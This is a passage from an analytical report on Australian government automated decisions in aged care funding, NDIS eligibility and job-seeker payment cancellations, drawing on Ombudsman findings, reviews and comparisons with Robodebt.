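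Version 2.0 does not require agencies to describe their registers or impact assessments in their public statements. Weatherall and colleagues suggested using the new version to improve the statements by having each one describe the agency's uses of AI and how it governs them. Without such a change, outsiders will find it hard to check whether agencies are meeting their new duties, most of which have deadlines of 15 December 2026 or later.

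## Automated decisions in aged care, disability support and job-seeker penalties

Three federal programs now use software, or are legally allowed to use it, for decisions that can affect people as much as a welfare debt. An algorithm sets the level of ongoing home care an older person receives, and assessors cannot change the result. A law passed in August 2026 lets computers make judgements about disability support. The government had paused its powers to cancel job seekers' payments because it had not been applying the law correctly, and it resumed cancellations in October 2026.

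### How the aged care tool sets a level of support

Support at Home, which helps older people stay in their own homes, began on 1 November 2025 under a new Aged Care Act. It has eight classifications for ongoing services, each with its own quarterly budget, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026). Someone placed one level too low therefore gets less help every quarter. Three more classifications cover short-term needs, such as care for people with three months or less to live.

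An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The assessor can also use up to 11 clinically validated tests. The version the department trialled in 2023 included tests of mobility, continence, depression and cognition. An algorithm then uses these entries to assign the person to a Support at Home level or a separate entry-level program, or classifies them as ineligible for ongoing home support.

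Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the calculation:

1. The person's functional abilities.
2. How well the person's needs are already being met.
3. "Compounding factors" that make the person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and support.

The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers. The third uses regression equations, which the Rules leave out. In its simplest form, a regression equation is

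score = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where c is a constant, each x records one fact about the person, and each w is the weight that statisticians have given that fact after studying earlier cases. Someone who knew every answer in their own assessment, but not the weights, could not work out whether the computer had classified them correctly.

In October 2025 an official told colleagues by email that independent experts could examine the algorithm, as the Royal Commission had recommended (recommendation 17.1), because it was "not a black box model". That was a fair description for people inside the department, who had the equations, but anyone relying on the Rules had only two of the three layers.

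### Why assessors cannot choose another level

An official called an assessment delegate, not the assessor, formally makes the decision under section 78 of the Act and must follow the criteria in the Rules. The department reads section 81-10 of the Rules as requiring the delegate to accept the algorithm's result for ongoing home support. The assessment manual that took effect on 1 November 2025 allows an override only to recommend short-term care or residential care, so an assessor who thinks a person needs level 4 cannot move them up from level 3.

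The software still had an override button, which prompted the assessor for a reason. The department planned to monitor how often assessors used it and to raise improper use with their employers through contract management. The restriction therefore came from the Rules and the department's supervision, and the department could have lifted it without rebuilding the software if the law had allowed.

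Officials said the change clarified when assessors could override the tool. But one question in their prepared questions and answers began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that assessors still used their judgement during the assessment, and that an algorithm built on more than 22,000 assessments would allocate money consistently.

Consistency is a serious argument for banning overrides. Two assessors can disagree about the same person, and with a fixed budget, generosity to one applicant may leave less for another. But if the questions leave out something important about the person, an assessor can't fix that by answering them skilfully. A ban may also tempt assessors to adjust their answers until the tool produces the level they think is right. The department would find that harder to detect than an override with a written reason.

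### What a review can change

A person who disagrees with their classification has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. If the assessment contains a mistake, a delegate can separately request a correction within 42 days.

The Rules limit what a reviewer can do. If a reviewer must apply the same criteria as the original delegate, the same answers will lead to the same level, even if the reviewer thinks it is too low. The reviewer can change the outcome only by finding that an answer was wrong or incomplete. That may require another assessment, because a reviewer cannot see from the file how well the person walks or whether they remember to take their medicine. Chaney described this problem when she complained that reviewers could only put new information through the same program.

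People could wait a long time for another assessment. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* records about 113,150 people waiting for an aged care assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. People seeking a second assessment might not wait as long, but their needs could change while they wait.

Reviewers have nevertheless changed about 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on. According to figures published by Aged Care Guide, they affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and a further 102 had no legal standing. The 59 per cent figure is not an estimate of the tool's error rate, because people with doubtful results are more likely to apply for review and to persist. Reviewers who set a decision aside also did not necessarily choose a new level. Applicants who withdrew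 may have accepted the result or given up.

### Evidence on the tool's accuracy

The department has pointed to its 2023 trial, which tested less than its size suggests. Assessors completed 22,002 assessments over three months, and the department used the data to develop its classification system. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed the data but not the model the department built from it. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed the continence and depression scales, probably because most did not meet the criteria for taking them. Few assessors used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, before the department reminded them to.

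Taylor Fry gave its opinion on the understanding that the classification system would at first run alongside existing funding assessments. The firm thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it determine funding. It did not examine whether the system would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker, so its review offers little support for making the tool's result binding.

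Aged Care Guide reports that a Senate hearing learned the algorithm had never been trialled before the rollout, while the department cites 22,000 trial assessments. These accounts may seem contradictory partly because the department had tried out the questions and collected data with them. That step was necessary, but it could not show whether the finished algorithm gave people the right level of support.

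An article in Aged Care Insite argues that the finished tool combines 11 tests, each with its own errors, and that these errors compound. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but because the algorithm sorts people into levels, even a small error near a boundary can change someone's budget. The article's stronger criticism is that no study has measured how well the tool's results predict the services people later need. It adds that the algorithm may systematically set funding lower than experts would. The department could test this by having experienced assessors classify a sample of people without seeing the algorithm's result. DHS made a similar comparison in 2014 between averaged debts and debts its staff had calculated by hand.

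### The aged care findings of October and November 2026

The Commonwealth Ombudsman published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate, and the public could not tell how the answers in an assessment produced a classification. The Ombudsman also criticised a second algorithm, which puts people approved for Support at Home into priority categories.

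The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with the Royal Commission's recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, and said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more. Those recommendations were addressed to the government as a whole, and 17.2 asked it only to consider an audit body, so one department could not have carried them out alone. The department is more clearly responsible for the lack of transparency, because it controlled what it published about its own algorithm. It released information on the classification algorithm on 6 October, 20 days before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

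The department replied that both the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the department had done this work on older versions of the tool and under the previous law. The investigation did not determine whether the tool's results were clinically right or how often people received a wrong result.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, had already introduced a bill to restore assessors' discretion, which would do most of what the Ombudsman recommended. The bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and let anyone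 assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment, HelloCare (2026) reported. It passed the Senate, but the government moved to shut down debate on it, according to Aged Care Insite.

The government instead expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Chaney, quoted by The Medical Republic, objected that the government's fix would cover only results that were "clearly incorrect". That test could be hard for an applicant to meet without knowing how the computer produced the result, and it would not help someone whose result was one level too low but not clearly wrong. The government has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

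By late November a Senate committee had also issued an interim report. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the committee called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm. The committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care, which push some older people into hospital. The algorithm is unlikely to be the only cause, since more than 100,000 people were already waiting for an assessment before Support at Home began.

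### What the disability law allows

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as personal care, therapy and equipment for people with significant disabilities. Many of its decisions require judgement, such as whether a support is reasonable and necessary for a particular person. *Will the New NDIS Law Leave People Behind?* (Hay, 2026) describes the changes Parliament made in August 2026 to the scheme's rules on eligibility, plans and funding. The Senate passed the bill on 18 August by 28 votes to 12, the lower house passed it the next day, and it became law on 20 August.

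The bill's provisions on automation went further than earlier Australian laws. Barlow, in *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*, reported while it was before Parliament that it was believed to be the first to allow a computer to make discretionary decisions. It covered three things that lawyers usually associate with a human decision-maker:

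- **Exercising a discretion:** choosing between outcomes when the law permits more than one.
- **Making an evaluative judgement:** deciding, for example, whether support is adequate or an expense is reasonable.
- **Forming a state of mind:** being satisfied, or holding an opinion, that something is true.

The wording on states of mind would probably remove the doubt that cases such as *Pintarich* raised about decisions no official has considered. But a power to automate a judgement should not make it lawful when the evidence cannot support it, just as section 6A did not make averaged debts lawful.

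The law permits automation but does not require it. The National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the scheme, could use a program for simple approvals and leave contested cases to staff. In September, however, Chaney told Parliament that the government was introducing automated tools to determine first whether people were eligible and then how much support they would receive.

It is unclear what limits the final Act places on the new power, and critics disagree with the government about its effect. Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, says the law removes the right of appeal and will take 240,000 people off the scheme. The claim about appeals is probably too broad, because a bill on tribunal reviews that Parliament was debating that same week would still have required tribunal members to give written reasons in disability insurance cases. That requirement would make little sense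 if those appeals were ending. Appeals could still be of little use, though, if the tribunal had to send cases back for a new assessment or accept a program's result.

The government's case for the wider law is mainly financial. The May 2026 budget forecast savings of $37.8 billion over four years, and the bill largely kept the cuts behind that figure, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026). Ministers worried about how fast spending was growing, and the opposition Coalition was expected to support the bill. The savings come from changes to eligibility and funding, and the figure does not show how much, if any, depends on automation. Even Chaney accepts the separate administrative argument that automation done well can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently, and help the government run a scheme as large as the NDIS.

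Disability groups worry about people who do not fit the standard case. Ross Joyce, who leads the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations, said members were concerned about how standardised assessments and automated decisions might affect access to support. The federation wants human review, and it wants people to be able to understand how these decisions are made. Other critics told SBS News that the cuts would do harm and questioned whether state services would be ready for people who lost NDIS support. The concern about state services would remain even if officials made every decision by hand, so it is an objection to the cuts and only indirectly to automation.

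### How job-seeker penalties build up

People on unemployment payments usually have to complete "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Employment service providers, most of them private organisations, record whether they do. The Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), which began in 2018, uses those records to determine payment suspensions and penalties.

Under the framework's original design, people who missed a requirement had their payment suspended, and received a demerit if they had no valid reason. Each demerit lasted six months. After three demerits, the provider had to check whether the person's requirements suited their circumstances. After five, Services Australia made its own assessment. If it found that the person could meet the requirements, they entered the "penalty zone". In this zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse cost them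 half a fortnight's payment, the second cost a whole fortnight's, and the third led to cancellation and a four-week wait before payments could restart.

This gave people several chances to explain themselves before they lost a payment permanently. It also meant that a mistake could carry forward. If an appointment was wrongly recorded as missed, the resulting demerit could lead to an assessment, and an official looking only at the latest failure might not notice the error.

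### The unlawful cancellations and the pause

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act covers penalties for repeated failures. A 2022 change to the law gave Services Australia officials more discretion over whether to cut off a payment. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reported that nobody updated the "predominantly automated" system to reflect the change, and that it kept stopping payments incorrectly for more than two years.

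In its 2025 report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined how this happened. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had developed the 2022 change but had not built it into its policies and processes. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments* reports that the agencies' cancellations under section 42AF(2) were not lawful. The law required someone to choose whether to cancel a payment, and the process did not provide for that choice. An official who properly considered each person's circumstances might well have cancelled some of those payments anyway.

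Forty-five job seekers had their payments cancelled automatically under a different provision, section 42AM, which covers people who do not re-engage with employment services as required after their payment is suspended. The government paused use of this section on 24 September 2024. The Ombudsman also referred to media reports of other faults in the computer system, some dating back to 2018, that had wrongly suspended or cancelled payments or exposed people to penalties.

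The Ombudsman released a second report on 9 December 2025, about cancellations under section 42AF(2)(d). The same day, DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted the recommendations that concerned the department. DEWR shared responsibility with Services Australia for some of the recommendations in both reports.

### The return of cancellations in October 2026

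DEWR announced on 19 October 2026 that some of the paused powers would return a week later. On 26 October, the day the Ombudsman criticised the aged care tool, the government could again cancel payments over compulsory activities. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) quotes the department as saying it was putting in place "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training".

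Those are the right areas to change, but the phrases are too general to show whether the department had solved the legal problem. To apply section 42AF(2), an official would need time to consider whether to cancel a payment, relevant information about the person, and a way to record a decision not to cancel. Better training would do little if the screen still took the official straight to cancellation.

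In the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), several members of DEWR's own reference group on the framework, including the Australian Council of Social Service and the national Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander legal service, said the department had not adequately shown how its processes would prevent unfair and unlawful decisions. They also said that callers to the national customer service line routinely waited more than three hours for help with unfair penalties. Waits that long make it harder for people to use their right to explain a missed appointment.

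These doubts are important because the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year before the pause, under the rules that were returning, according to the same statement. That total does not show how many cancellations were unlawful. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reported welfare groups' warnings that people could be left without money for food or rent. A person can ask for a review and may recover the money later, but must still pay rent in the meantime.

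### Likenesses to Robodebt and their limits

Critics have compared each of these programs with Robodebt. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, made the comparison because clinical assessors had to accept the algorithm's result even when they disagreed with it. The table compares the three programs and Robodebt on the same questions.

| Question | Robodebt | Aged care tool | Disability law | Job-seeker penalties |
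|---|---|---|---|---|
| What information goes in? | Yearly wages from employers | An assessor's answers about the person's needs | Standardised assessments of the person | Records of appointments, job applications and other activities |
| What does the computer decide? | That a person owes a debt, and how much | Level and priority of home support | Potentially eligibility and support, including matters of judgement | Suspensions and, in some cases, cancellations |
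| Can an official change the result first? | Not in most OCI cases; later officers had little choice | Not for ongoing home support | Unclear | The law gives a discretion, but the earlier system left it out |
| How can people challenge it? | Internal review, then a tribunal | Request within 28 days; the Rules limit the outcome | Tribunal review appears to continue, but its practical reach is unclear | Internal review, then a tribunal |
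| What is known about errors? | Frequently inaccurate | Reviewers changed 132 decisions; overall error rate unknown | Too new to judge | Unlawful cancellations; system faults since 2018 |

The aged care tool uses much better evidence than Robodebt did. An assessor meets the person and asks about their present needs, while DHS relied on a yearly wage total. The classification may still be wrong, but the information behind it is relevant to the decision. The tool resembles Robodebt in that someone who can see that the result looks wrong has no authority to change it. Amato's compliance officer had a similar problem, but also lacked the evidence to calculate the right figure.

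The legal position also differs, because officials ran Robodebt without the change to the law that DSS had advised was necessary, whereas the Aged Care Rules require assessors to accept the algorithm's result. A court could therefore find an individual result harsh without finding it unlawful. If the accuracy problems that critics suspect are real, the tool is closer to the case Carney imagined, a scheme with Robodebt's faults except its illegality. Amato could defeat her debt by showing that it had no proper basis, but an older person with a lawful but inadequate classification may need Parliament to change the rules.

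Job-seeker penalties resemble Robodebt most closely in their legal failure. In both cases, software continued a process that the law did not support, and two agencies shared responsibility for it. Robodebt debts lacked evidence that payslips could have supplied, whereas the payment cancellations failed because nobody exercised the discretion that Parliament had given officials, which perfect records would not have fixed. Cancellations can also affect people more immediately, because they remove income people are living on, while many Robodebt notices went to people who had left the welfare system.

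Comparing the disability scheme to Robodebt is mostly a warning about the future. There is no record yet of computers making the judgements that the new law permits, so calling the scheme a second Robodebt assumes errors that nobody has shown. The incentives are similar, because the government has again budgeted for large savings before anyone can know how the decisions will turn out, and those savings would be harder to achieve if more people were found eligible. But Parliament debated the automation power openly, whereas the Cabinet papers for Robodebt left out income averaging.

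Outside scrutiny has also been more direct this time. Glenn reported on the OCI within a year of its launch but did not address its legality. The Ombudsman reported on the aged care tool within a year of the start of Support at Home and told the department that its administration was unreasonable. The year before, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) had used one man's complaint to explain why agencies must be willing to check automated decisions. But the Ombudsman can only recommend changes. The department noted the aged care report's central recommendation without accepting it, and until January 2027 at the earliest, an assessor who believes the computer has placed someone too low must still record the computer's answer.
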